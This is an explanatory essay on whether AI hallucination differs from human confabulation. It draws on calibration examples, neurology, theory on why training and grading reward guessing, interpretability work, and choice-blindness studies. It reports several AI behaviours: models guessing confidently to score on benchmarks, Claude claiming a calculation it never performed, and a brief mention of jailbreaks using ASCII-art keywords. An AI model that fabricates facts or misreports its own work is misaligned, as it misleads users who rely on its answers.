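# Is fluent confabulation distinctive to AI or shared with human experts?

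## The claim that AI errors lack warning signs

Developers train a large language model to predict text, then train it further to answer requests. Its answers are fluent, but some are false. It may give a wrong date, or write a legal brief that cites a nonexistent case. Hallucination is the AI field's broad term for plausible output that is false or unsupported. Some writers prefer the narrower term confabulation, which means a false or unfounded statement offered as true without intent to deceive. Neurologists use the same word for a clinical symptom.

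People, including experts, also say false things confidently. Writers on AI disagree about whether human and AI errors of this kind differ in a way that matters to people relying on the answer. One common view is that human mistakes come with warning signs, such as a pause, an "I think" or a known weakness in the subject, while a model's mistakes come with none.

Schneier and Sanders (2025) set out this view in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*. Human errors, they wrote, tend to come at the edge of what a person knows, so most people would make mistakes on calculus problems, and someone who makes one such mistake is likely to make others. Errors also become more frequent when people are tired or distracted. People tend to admit ignorance in the same areas where they make mistakes, so someone who gets calculus problems wrong will probably also answer "I don't know" to calculus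 questions. Institutions have designed safeguards around these patterns. Casinos rotate their dealers because a dealer who does one task for too long makes mistakes, and hospital staff write on the limb before an operation and count the instruments.

Schneier and Sanders argue that a model's errors follow none of these patterns. The errors come at seemingly random times and are spread evenly across subjects, so a model might be as likely to get a calculus question wrong as to propose that cabbages eat goats. The model is also just as confident when it is obviously wrong as when it is right. Schneier and Sanders explicitly set aside the frequency and severity of errors to focus on their weirdness, and they conclude that AI needs its own security systems.

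Each of the human patterns supplies an error cue, which is a sign that a statement is more likely to be wrong. People can notice these cues before checking the statement. A hedge applies to a single sentence, fatigue to a stretch of hours, and the edge of knowledge to a whole subject. Clustering helps only after someone has caught a first mistake. A speaker could lack one of these cues and have the others, so the claim that AI errors have no warning signs is several claims, and some could be true while others are false. Schneier and Sanders offer no error counts for any of them, for either humans or AI.

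They also concede that many AI errors resemble human ones. Small changes to a question can produce very different answers from a model, but survey researchers see the same effect when they reword an opinion poll. Models tend to choose words that were common in their training data, guessing "America" when the right answer is a less familiar place, which may resemble the human habit of giving the first answer that comes to mind. Some models lose track of the middle of a long document, as people do. Many of the tricks that get a model to break its developers' rules look like ordinary social engineering, such as pretending to be someone else or passing a request off as a joke. Other tricks would not fool a person. One group got models to answer dangerous questions by drawing the key words as pictures made of typed characters. They also grant that people occasionally make random, incomprehensible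 mistakes, but reply that this is rare, that it often points to a more serious problem, and that such people seldom hold positions where they make decisions.

One of their suggested remedies slightly weakens the claim that AI errors lack warning signs. Because a machine does not tire of repetition, they propose asking a model the same question several times in different words and combining the answers. Disagreement among the answers is itself a warning sign, although it does not appear in any single answer and a user has to run extra queries to find it.

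The part about admitted ignorance is also a claim about particular models at a particular time. It had support when Schneier and Sanders wrote. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) examined publicly deployed models and found that they tended not to express uncertainty even when their answers were incorrect. Later models vary. IBM's *The hidden incentives driving AI hallucinations* describes an OpenAI study that used SimpleQA, a set of factual questions that a model may decline to answer. A small GPT-5 model declined more questions and made fewer errors than OpenAI's o4-mini, which guessed much more often and gave wrong answers 75 percent of the time. Judged by accuracy alone, o4-mini had looked better. In May 2026 the AI company Anthropic claimed further progress for its model Claude Opus 4.8. According to The Indian Express' *Claude Opus 4.8 prioritises honesty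 over overconfidence, says Anthropic*, early testers found it more likely to flag uncertainty about its work, and Anthropic's own evaluations found it around four times less likely than its predecessor to leave flaws in its own code unmentioned. Those are a vendor's figures about its own product. Still, models differ so much in how often they admit ignorance that it is hard to treat a failure to do so as a fixed property of AI.

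### Amodei's reply, and three questions

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, seemed to take the opposite position at the company's first developer event in May 2025. He said that the answer depends on how one measures, that he suspected models "probably hallucinate less than humans", and that they hallucinate "in more surprising ways". TechCrunch reported the remark, and Business Today's *Anthropic CEO says AI hallucinates less than humans now* (2025) reproduces it.

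Amodei offered thin evidence. According to the summary in Digital Watch's *Anthropic defends AI despite hallucinations*, he noted that people from broadcasters to politicians frequently make mistakes too. This shows that human error is common but gives no error rate for people or AI. Business Today adds that Claude 3.5 had beaten people on factual quizzes in internal tests. It also says Amodei repeated his claim at VivaTech, a trade fair in Paris, but this part of the account deserves little weight because the article is dated 26 May and Nolan (2025), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says he disagrees with almost everything Anthropic CEO Dario*, places the fair in June.

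Amodei also allowed that the confident tone of a model's false statements might be a problem. Since he also said that models err in "more surprising ways", he has granted most of what Schneier and Sanders assert, which is that AI errors are strange and confidently stated. They leave open how many errors there are, while he says AI probably makes fewer than humans. They could both be right, because the dispute involves three different questions, about the kind, frequency and scale of errors.

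Whether AI errors differ in kind from human errors depends on whether human errors carry cues that AI errors lack. Researchers can test this by giving people and models the same questions, recording how confident each answer sounds, and checking whether wrong answers sound less confident. If they do for people but not for models, Schneier and Sanders are right. The comparison has to use the same medium for both, because hesitation and self-correction are features of speech that are missing from a human expert's edited memorandum as well as from a model's output.

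Some writers mean something stronger by a difference in kind. An essayist in Scientific American argues that a model cannot know when it is hallucinating because it cannot represent truth, and that this matters more than how often it is wrong, since people are wrong too. That claim is about how the system works internally. It would explain missing warning signs, but it does not follow from them, because a speaker can sense doubt and leave it out of the answer. In *Deconstructing Geoffrey Hinton’s weakest argument*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus transcribes a talk in which Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people confabulate "all the time" and offered Marcus's own views on neural networks as an example. Marcus answered that similar behaviour can have quite different causes, and that he had never met a person who would invent, except as a joke, something as outlandish as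 a pet chicken for him named Henrietta. Hinton was talking about how common confabulation is, and Marcus about what causes it and how odd the results are, so neither really answered the other.

Whether AI or people make confident errors more often depends heavily on what counts as hallucination. If it covers every confident statement that turns out false, it includes people's failed forecasts and misremembered names, and Amodei's suspicion that people hallucinate more often than AI becomes easy to believe. If it covers only invented particulars, such as a court case that never took place, the human count is much smaller. The choice of questions matters as much. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports on Halluhard, a test that Swiss and German researchers built from 950 opening questions on legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming,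 each with two follow-ups. The best set-up they tried, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, hallucinated in about 30 percent of cases, and in about 60 percent without the search. Newer models have since replaced it. Rates from a deliberately demanding test cannot show who errs more until people answer the same questions under the same conditions.

At scale, a source with a low error rate can still produce many errors. An analyst who makes 50 factual claims a day and gets 2 percent wrong would make one error a day. A model that makes 50,000 claims a day and gets 1 percent wrong would make 500, despite having half the error rate. A model's errors may also repeat. Two analysts working separately will probably make different mistakes, so a reader who compares their reports can spot the conflict. Two readers who ask the same model the same question may get the same false answer and take the agreement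 for confirmation. However, volume also makes a model easier to check, because a tester can ask it thousands of questions in a day and map where it fails, while a specialist may need years to build up a record that anyone could study.

### Misjudgements, confabulations, bluffs and lies

Counting errors by AI or human experts requires classifying each one carefully. For example, a client might ask his lawyer whether any court has ruled on a problem like his own.

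- She has read the leading case, concludes that it plainly covers him, and tells him so. The judge later disagrees. This is a confident misjudgement: the evidence was real, and she weighed it badly.
- She sincerely recalls a helpful ruling from 1998 and describes it to him. No court ever gave such a ruling. This is a confabulation.
- She has never looked into the matter, is aware of that, and tells him that the courts settled it long ago. This is a bluff, which means speaking as if one knew while aware that one does not. It might even turn out to be true.
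- She knows that the courts ruled the other way and tells him that they ruled for people like him. This is a lie.

The client hears the same assured sentence whether the lawyer has misjudged, is bluffing or is confabulating. The cases differ in the lawyer's evidence and in what she believed about it, and the client can see neither. The distinction still has practical uses. More evidence might correct a misjudgement. A penalty for wrong answers could deter a bluffer, who can choose to stop, but not someone who confabulates, because she doesn't know she is doing it.

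There is dispute over how to classify a model's false statements. *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*, an essay on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, places them close to bluffing. It gives the example of a student who didn't study and has to write about the cotton gin. He could write that Thomas Edison invented it in 1910 and cite a historian named John Smith, with a tiny chance of earning a mark. Hardly anyone does this, because the embarrassment outweighs the possible mark. The essay argues that training rewards a model for correct guesses and doesn't punish wrong ones, so the model guesses without that shame. The essay's original title called the errors lies, because researchers had found activity related to deception inside models as they hallucinated. Friends talked the author out of it, arguing that a model that produces "John Smith" is giving its best guess, at very long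 odds, and has no better answer to hide.

If this account is right, "confabulation" is the wrong word, because a confabulator is unaware of inventing, while the model has some internal trace of how weak its guess is. The difference between people and models would then lie in incentives. The account also predicts that many more people would bluff if wrong guesses had no penalty and nobody followed them up.

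### Calibration and resolution

Being "just as confident when wrong" is different from being overconfident, though the two sound alike. Overconfidence means stating confidence higher than the share of answers that are right. For example, three speakers each answer 100 questions, attach a percentage to every answer, and get 80 right. A says "80 percent sure" every time. B says 90 percent on 60 answers, of which 54 are right, and 65 percent on the other 40, of which 26 are right. C says 99 percent every time.

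| Speaker | Stated confidence | Average when right | Average when wrong | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% on all 100 | 80% | 80% | 0.50 |
| B | 90% on 60, 65% on 40 | 81.9% | 72.5% | 0.69 |
| C | 99% on all 100 | 99% | 99% | 0.50 |

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. A is calibrated, since 80 percent of the answers marked "80 percent" are right. B is also calibrated, because 54 out of 60 is 90 percent and 26 out of 40 is 65 percent. C is overconfident by 19 points.

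Resolution is how much more confident a speaker is when right than when wrong, and only B has any. A common measure of it is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer carries higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. B's 80 right and 20 wrong answers make 1,600 pairs. The right answer has the higher figure in 54 × 14 = 756 of them, and the two figures tie in 688. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of (756 + 344) / 1,600, or about 0.69.

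Resolution matters most to anyone who has to check the answers. Of B's 20 errors, 14 are among the 40 doubtful answers, so a checker who reads only those 40 finds 14 mistakes. With A or C, the checker can't tell which answers are more likely to be wrong and would have to read 70 to expect to find 14 mistakes. B could also abstain on the doubtful 40. That would leave 6 errors in 60 answers, cutting the error rate from 20 to 10 percent, but it would also withhold 26 right answers.

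Schneier and Sanders's sentence about confidence therefore describes A as well as C. Teaching C to say "80 percent" would fix the overconfidence but leave the errors just as hard to find. Overconfidence can also increase without making errors harder to find. Suppose B said 99 percent where he used to say 90, and 90 where he used to say 65. He would be overconfident by about 15 points, but his AUROC would not change, and a colleague who had learned his habits would still know which 40 answers to check. Research on AI users separates the same two properties. UC Irvine (2025) describes work by Mark Steyvers and colleagues, who use "calibration gap" for the difference between what models know and what people think they know, and "discrimination gap" for how well people and models can tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

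## How invented answers arise in brains and in language models

Doctors have known for more than a century that a person can state falsehoods with complete conviction. The Russian psychiatrist Sergei Korsakoff, for whom Korsakoff's syndrome is named, described such patients, many of them malnourished alcoholics with severe memory loss. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage*, a review of brain injury studies, notes that confabulation is sometimes called "honest lying" and that patients typically tell their false stories with conviction. According to *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury*, they have a "great feeling of rightness" and resist correction. Their statements therefore lack the hesitation and hedging that Schneier and Sanders associate with human error. People rarely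 consult such patients as experts, but their injuries help to show how a healthy brain suppresses false answers.

### Confabulation in patients

Neurologists distinguish provoked confabulations, which come in reply to a question, from spontaneous ones. *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation* traces the distinction to 1901, when Bonhoeffer separated dream-like spontaneous confabulations from "confabulations of embarrassment", which seemed to cover a gap in memory. A provoked confabulation can be as slight as a wrong word in a memory test, and healthy people sometimes fill gaps this way too. Patients with the most severe spontaneous form act on what they say.

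*Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* (Schnider, 2013) describes two patients with the severe form. A retired psychiatrist, in hospital after a burst aneurysm, believed she worked there and repeatedly left therapy sessions to see her patients. A young lawyer with brain inflammation searched desperately for her files because she thought she was due in court. Both beliefs had some basis in reality, and the false ideas of such patients mostly go back to real experiences, usually habits.

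Researchers tested whether patients confabulate to hide what they have forgotten by asking them questions that almost nobody can answer, such as what they did on March 13, 1985, or who was president of Mexico in 1975. *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* reports that the patients did not confabulate on questions where a healthy person would say "I don't know", which makes that explanation doubtful.

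Schnider proposes that these patients have lost a filter that marks a memory as irrelevant to the present. His group tests the filter with a long series of pictures. On the first run, people say whether each picture has already appeared, and they can answer correctly by relying on familiarity. On the second run, the same pictures return, and people must point out only the repeats within that run. Familiarity no longer helps, because they have seen every picture before. Healthy people still make very few errors, and patients with amnesia who do not confabulate do as well as they did on the first run. Confabulating patients more and more often say that a picture has already appeared in the current run when it has not. The more they made this error, the more disoriented they were about the date and their surroundings, and patients who recovered on the test also stopped confabulating.

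The injuries fit this account. In patients with a well-defined injury, the damage was in the posterior medial orbitofrontal cortex, at the base of the frontal lobes, or in regions directly connected to it. Electrical recordings from healthy brains suggest that the filter acts 200 to 300 milliseconds after a memory becomes active, before the person recognizes its content at 400 to 600 milliseconds. A patient whose filter fails would then not sense that anything was wrong, which would explain the lack of hesitation.

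Many researchers explain confabulation as a two-stage process in which memory produces a candidate answer and monitoring fails to stop it. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* (de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues, 2026) describes monitoring as an "editor" that compares the candidate with earlier memories, with what the person has already said and with the task at hand. Schnider's filter also tests a memory before the person uses it, but he distinguishes it from deliberate checking. Tasks in which people consciously work out where a memory came from rely on a different part of the frontal lobes, and performance on them does not predict who will act on confabulations. *No Influence of Positive Emotion on Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* lists several alternatives to the two-stage account, including a disturbed sense of time and a wish to keep a coherent picture of oneself.

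The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga studied people who invented answers for another reason. Surgeons had cut the main bundle of fibres between the two hemispheres of their brains to control severe epilepsy, so a picture shown to one hemisphere did not reach the other. In a test from the 1970s, Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a chicken claw to the left hemisphere of a patient they called P.S. and a snow scene to his right hemisphere, then asked him to point to related pictures. He pointed to a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left, which the right hemisphere controls. His left hemisphere, which controlled his speech, had received no information about the snow. When asked about his choices, P.S. said that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. Gazzaniga called the process that produces such explanations "the interpreter".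 Experimenters have since led healthy people to invent reasons too.

P.S. had no trouble telling past from present. The speaking half of his brain lacked a fact and received no signal that the fact was missing.

### Why predicting text produces errors

A language model can lack a fact in a similar way. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Models invent answers to such questions more readily than the patients who were asked about the president of Mexico.

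Kalai and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, trace such errors to the two stages of training. In the first stage, pretraining, a developer adjusts the model until the probabilities it gives to stretches of text match those in a huge collection of writing. A model can learn spelling from examples because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays don't. If the training text never mentions a certain woman's birthday, the model still knows what a sentence about a birthday looks like, but it can do no better than give each of the 365 dates the same probability. If it then writes a date, it will be wrong 364 times in 365.

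The general proof compares writing statements with marking them. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true ones from the training distribution and the other half are false ones picked at random. Any model can take this test by marking a statement as valid whenever it gives the statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible false statements. Kalai and colleagues prove that

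error rate when writing ≥ 2 × (error rate on the test) − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, is a measure of miscalibration. It compares the total probability that the model and the training distribution give to the statements above the threshold. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a large δ could improve its predictions just by rescaling its probabilities.

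The birthday example shows how the bound works. One date is true and 364 are false. The model gives each date a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so it marks every date as invalid. This is correct for the false half of the test and wrong for the true half, so its error rate on the test is one half. No date passes the threshold, so δ is zero. The bound is then 1 − 1/364, or 99.7 percent. The model's rate of 364 errors in 365 also rounds to 99.7 percent.

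To estimate how many facts are missing like this, Kalai and colleagues borrow a method from Alan Turing. If 20 of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings are of species she has seen only once, the method puts the chance that her next bird belongs to a new species at about 20 percent. In the same way, facts that appear once in the training text indicate how many never appeared. Their theorem for arbitrary facts says that, with at least 99 percent probability,

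error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, N is the number of training examples, and |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any one question. For birthdays with s at 20 percent, a hundred million examples and δ at zero, the other terms take off about two percentage points, which leaves an error rate of at least 18 percent. They also show that a calibrated model can get down to roughly s, so the bound is close to the best possible.

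An earlier version of the argument appeared in Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which left out questions and the option of saying "I don't know". *Innovation* (2026) separates that paper's claim that a calibrated model must hallucinate from its claim about how often. It also points out that one form of the earlier bound is uninformative once the training text is large enough relative to the number of unseen statements, unless one adds an assumption about how probable those statements are.

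All of this assumes training text without mistakes. Real text contains errors that a model can copy, which would raise the rate. Some errors also have nothing to do with missing facts. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered "2" or "3" in ten trials. A related model that reasons step by step spelled the word out and correctly counted one.

The proof does not show that every system must hallucinate. A program with a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers could output "I don't know" for everything else and never hallucinate. But it would predict ordinary text poorly, and pretraining rewards accurate prediction.

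### Why grading rewards a guess

Developers could use the second stage of training, post-training, to teach a model to abstain when it doesn't know the answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A model with a 20 percent chance of being right scores 0.2 on average by guessing and 0 by abstaining, so a developer who wants a high score has a reason to train it to guess. If the tests deducted one point for a wrong answer, the same guess would average 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6, and abstaining would be better.

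"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes that each test question state the penalty for a wrong answer. To make a model answer only when it is more than t confident, the test should give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know", and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A guess with probability p of being right then scores p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) on average, which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 at a threshold of 50 percent, 3 at 75 percent (the paper mistakenly prints 2), and 9 at 90 percent.

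Comparing o4-mini with a small GPT-5 model on SimpleQA shows how much the scoring matters. The figures come from OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025). The last two columns give the points each model would earn per 100 questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong answers cost nothing | Wrong answers cost one point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24 | −51 |
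| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22 | −4 |

With the penalty, o4-mini goes from leading by two points to trailing by 47. Even the more cautious model would then have scored higher by declining every question, since only 46 percent of the answers it gave were right.

Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular tests of language models and found that nine marked answers as right or wrong, with no credit for abstaining. Giving a model a search tool does not remove the incentive to guess, because guessing is still the only way to earn credit when the search finds nothing useful.

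People face the same incentive in exams, and Kalai and colleagues compare a model's false answers to those of students who bluff. Several exams have deducted points for wrong answers to discourage bluffing, including India's entrance exams for engineering and medicine and earlier versions of the American SAT. Outside school, someone who makes up birthdays is soon embarrassed, but Kalai and colleagues describe models as always in "test-taking" mode. Their account is close to the one in *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* but adds a formal model of the incentive.

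The argument shows what would earn the most points, but it doesn't measure how much of any model's behaviour comes from grading. Co-author Santosh Vempala calls the work "entirely theoretical" in a talk also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. The comparison between o4-mini and the newer model doesn't isolate the effect of grading either, since the two may differ in many ways besides what their training rewarded.

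### Checks inside a model

Anthropic researchers looked inside the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku for a mechanism that determines whether it answers a question. They looked for "features", patterns of activity inside the model that correspond to recognisable concepts, and traced how these affect one another. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes the work, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives the full account.

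Researchers found that a language model declined to answer by default. One circuit, which is on unless something suppresses it, leads the model to say that it lacks the information. When a question concerns someone familiar, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for "known entities" switch this circuit off. For Michael Batkin, a name the model did not know, the circuit stayed on and the model declined. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features while asking about Batkin, the model quite consistently claimed that he played chess. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because changing the features changed the answer.

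The same failure can happen without interference. If the model recognises a name but has no other information about the person, the known-entity features may still switch off the refusal, and the model then produces a plausible answer.

Familiarity misleads both Schnider's patients and the model. The patients mistake a familiar picture for one from the current run, and the model treats a familiar name as if it knew the facts about the person. The mechanisms differ, however. Schnider's filter stops memories that would otherwise pass, and damage to it lets everything through. Claude declines to answer by default unless familiarity suppresses the refusal, so it makes errors when familiarity falsely signals knowledge. The evidence on Claude covers only part of one model, which is no longer current. Anthropic says that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short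 prompts, and that some of what it shows may be an artifact of the tools.

Knowing where a piece of information came from is another useful check. Reality monitoring is the ability to tell what one has perceived from what one has imagined, and psychologists have linked its failure to confabulation. Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, adapted a test of this ability for six openly available models. Five were Gemma and Llama models of conventional design, with 12 billion to 70 billion parameters, and the sixth was a larger model that uses only part of its network at a time. The researchers supplied both words of some word pairs and only the first word of others, for which the model made up the second. The model then had to label each second word as its own or the researchers'.

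When asked straight away, the models recognised their own words every time, because the words were still there in the exchange. After a block of other pairs, they correctly attributed only 47.6 percent of their own words and 66.4 percent of the words the researchers had supplied, where guessing would give 50 percent. Without feedback on their answers, the models recognised 38.5 percent of their own words and credited the rest to the user. People doing similar tasks also tend to mistake what they imagined for something they perceived. After the delay, the models were no more confident overall when they were right than when they were wrong, although this average combined two small effects in opposite directions.

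A model that mistakes its own earlier guess for something the user said could build on that guess as established fact. The study shows that this can happen in fairly small models with lists of words. It does not show how often this happens in ordinary conversations or in the leading systems of 2026, and it used earlier human results only as a rough comparison.

### Missing knowledge and misused knowledge

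When a model gives a false answer, it may lack the fact or have it and fail to use it. Researchers have tried to tell these cases apart by repeating the question, and in this work they have given "confabulation" conflicting meanings.

In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) used "confabulation" for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. An arbitrary answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed, a number that affects which words the model picks. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gave the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one. Their method had the model answer each question ten times and grouped the answers by meaning. Entropy, a measure of spread, is zero if all ten answers mean the same thing and one bit if they split evenly between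 two meanings. High entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.79, against 0.69 for a version that looked only at wording. Their definition left out errors that a model repeats consistently because its training text contained them, and the method cannot catch those errors.

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, define confabulation differently from the earlier paper, which Gal also worked on. They take a question that a model got wrong, then reword it, vary the instructions and change the settings that control how the model picks its words. If the model answers correctly in any of these trials, they call the original error a "semantic illusion". If it never answers correctly and never expresses doubt, they call the error a confabulation. If it never answers correctly but expresses doubt at least once, they classify the case as expressed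 uncertainty rather than hallucination.

The term "semantic illusion" comes from research on people. Many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although they know the story is about Noah. De Boer and colleagues report that models can make the same mistake.

The two papers therefore classify the same behaviour differently.

| What repeated asking produces | Farquhar and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
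|---|---|---|
| Some right answers and some wrong ones | Confabulation | Semantic illusion |
| A different wrong answer each time | Confabulation | Confabulation |
| The same wrong answer each time | Not a confabulation | Confabulation |

Kim and colleagues tried their scheme on two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. When the instructions asked only for an answer, 62 percent of the wrong cases were semantic illusions, 36 percent were confabulations and 2 percent were expressed uncertainty. When the instructions also invited the model to say "I don't know" if uncertain, confabulations fell to 4 percent and expressed uncertainty rose to 32 percent, while semantic illusions barely changed, at 64 percent. This suggests that the models had some usable sign of ignorance when they lacked a fact, but much less when they had the fact and misapplied it.

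The criteria for these labels are lenient, though. A single right answer among all the versions counts as knowledge, so a lucky guess could get a confabulation labeled as a semantic illusion. A single admission of doubt counts as uncertainty, so the 32 percent does not mean that the model would hedge whenever a user asked the question. Seven detection methods based on uncertainty missed, on average, half of the few confabulations that remained. Methods that used a model's internal activity detected confabulations better than methods that used its words.

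### Whether a different mechanism makes a different kind of error

Gary Marcus argues in *Humans versus Machines* that language models' errors differ from people's because they come from "a different underlying process". People say false things for many reasons: they lie, misremember, fail to think, take drugs or suffer from mental disorders. A model, he says, reconstructs which words are likely in a given context, and this process produces both true and false statements. He adds that models can't distinguish truth from falsehood, can't reason reliably and never check their output.

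Kalai and colleagues' proof supports part of this by showing that fitting the distribution of text leads to errors even when the text contains none. But models are not unique in producing true and false statements from the same source. On Schnider's account, a confabulating patient recalls a misplaced memory in the same way as a relevant one, and the patient's behaviour "sometimes agrees, sometimes disagrees with reality". Claude's default refusal is also a counterexample to the claim that models never check anything. It is a crude check on whether the model has information about the subject, and it never compares the finished answer with the world.

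Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, prefer "confabulation" to "hallucination" because a hallucination is a false perception and models perceive nothing. That argument does not depend on anatomy, but they also liken a model to the left hemisphere of the brain working without the right, with a human reviewer supplying what the right hemisphere would add. The split-brain cases make this comparison appealing. Schnider's evidence supports it less, because he traces the severe form of confabulation to the orbitofrontal cortex and its connections, while Smith and colleagues rely on a broad contrast between the hemispheres.

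In *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater reject both words. They use Harry Frankfurt's definition of a bullshitter as someone who doesn't care whether a statement is true, unlike a liar, who cares about the truth enough to hide it. They argue that a model is built to produce convincing text with no concern for truth, so its true statements are bullshit as much as its false ones. They object that "confabulation" implies something unusual happens only when the answer is false. Sarah Fisher partly answers this kind of argument in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential* (2024). She accepts that models can bullshit, in the sense of answering factual questions without first assessing whether the answer is true, but argues that suitable guardrails can prevent it.

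Anthropic's results favour Fisher's position. When asked for the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes claimed to have done a calculation that the researchers could find no trace of, which Anthropic calls bullshitting in Frankfurt's sense. The same model declined to answer when asked about Michael Batkin. Whether it knew anything about the subject affected its response about Batkin but apparently not its response about the cosine, so indifference to truth describes some of its answers better than others.

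Similar functions can have different mechanisms. De Boer and colleagues find that patients and models both produce plausible details and coherent stories, but describe the underlying mechanisms as fundamentally different. A model has no life to remember and no career to return to. The known-entity features still show that both can fail at a similar function, withholding an answer that only seems familiar. Mechanisms vary even among people, since P.S. invented his explanation with no sign of the orbitofrontal damage that Schnider found. If a different mechanism were enough to make an error different in kind, human confabulation would also have to count as several kinds of error.

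A reader can't tell from a false sentence what produced it, but knowing the mechanism can help the reader decide which sentences to check. If Kalai and colleagues are right, invented facts should be most common on subjects the training text rarely covers. They note that models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong. Schneier and Sanders, by contrast, expected errors to be spread evenly across subjects. A reader who accepts the first account would check an obscure dissertation title or a little-known court case before a famous one, much as a colleague would be wary of a specialist speaking outside her field.

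Readers can apply that cue only roughly, because they cannot see how often a fact appeared in the training text and have to judge by how well known it seems. The cue may also miss the errors that Kim and colleagues call semantic illusions, because a model can give the right fact in reply to one wording of a question and a false one in reply to another. These errors made up most of the wrong answers in the two models they studied.

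## Experiments that catch people and models inventing reasons or knowledge

Nobody can look up why a stranger preferred one candidate to another, the way they could check a date. Psychologists have therefore designed experiments in which they know that certain answers are false. They secretly control what influences a choice, or make up a term and ask people whether they know it. They can then compare the false answers with true ones for hesitation, detail and confidence. Researchers have begun to run similar tests on language models.

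### Reasons for choosing between identical stockings

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. In their best-known experiment, passers-by compared articles of clothing laid out in a row. Wu (2026) reports in *Aligning to Illusions* that four pairs of stockings were identical, yet people preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position, and people described differences between the pairs that did not exist. According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, virtually everyone denied being influenced by position when the researchers asked directly.

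Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people asked to explain a choice judge what would plausibly cause such a choice and report that, rather than remembering how they decided. A shopper who believes that people choose stockings for the fabric will mention the fabric. These explanations are often true, because the real cause is often the obvious one, but on this account people produce true and false explanations by the same process.

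Nisbett and Wilson also noticed that people hesitate over some questions about their own minds and not others. Someone asked how she remembered her mother's maiden name will usually say that she doesn't know and that it just came to her. But if she is asked why she likes a friend, she answers fluently. So people do admit ignorance, as Schneier and Sanders expect, when the question is about memory, but not when it is about their reasons.

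People can also invent a past opinion. In an experiment by Bem and McConnell that Nisbett and Wilson describe, people wrote essays against their own views. Those who believed they had written freely moved towards the position in the essay. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinion. The control group remembered their earlier views accurately.

Later work struggled to build on these findings. *How something can be said about telling more than we can know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) describes how researchers compared people's explanations of their own behaviour with guesses by outsiders who had only read about the situation. If the outsiders were just as accurate, the people seemed to have no privileged information. But so many things could affect both groups that one critic, White, judged the original proposal untestable. The stockings experiment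 is also limited because it shows that position influenced the group, but not which shoppers it influenced.

### Defending a choice that nobody made

The same Swedish group had already tested individuals in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005). They showed each of 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three pairs, the experimenter used a hidden second card to hand over the face the person had just rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. The group called the failure to notice the swap "choice blindness".

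The researchers dropped two people who had seen how the trick worked, which left 354 switches. People noticed 46 of them (13 percent) at the time. Even those who had unlimited time and saw clearly different faces noticed no more than 27 percent. Adding every switch that people identified in interviews afterwards brought the total across all the groups to at most 26 percent.

Most people instead explained a choice they had not made. Some praised a feature that only the substituted face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde woman. A few gave their original reason even though it no longer fitted, such as the smile of a woman who looked solemn in the photograph they were holding. Raters who did not know which explanations followed a switch scored them all for certainty, detail and emotion, and found no difference between the false and true ones. The false explanations were about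 as long as the true ones and contained no more laughter. The only difference was that people questioned their own motives more often after a switch, though in only 5 percent of the false explanations.

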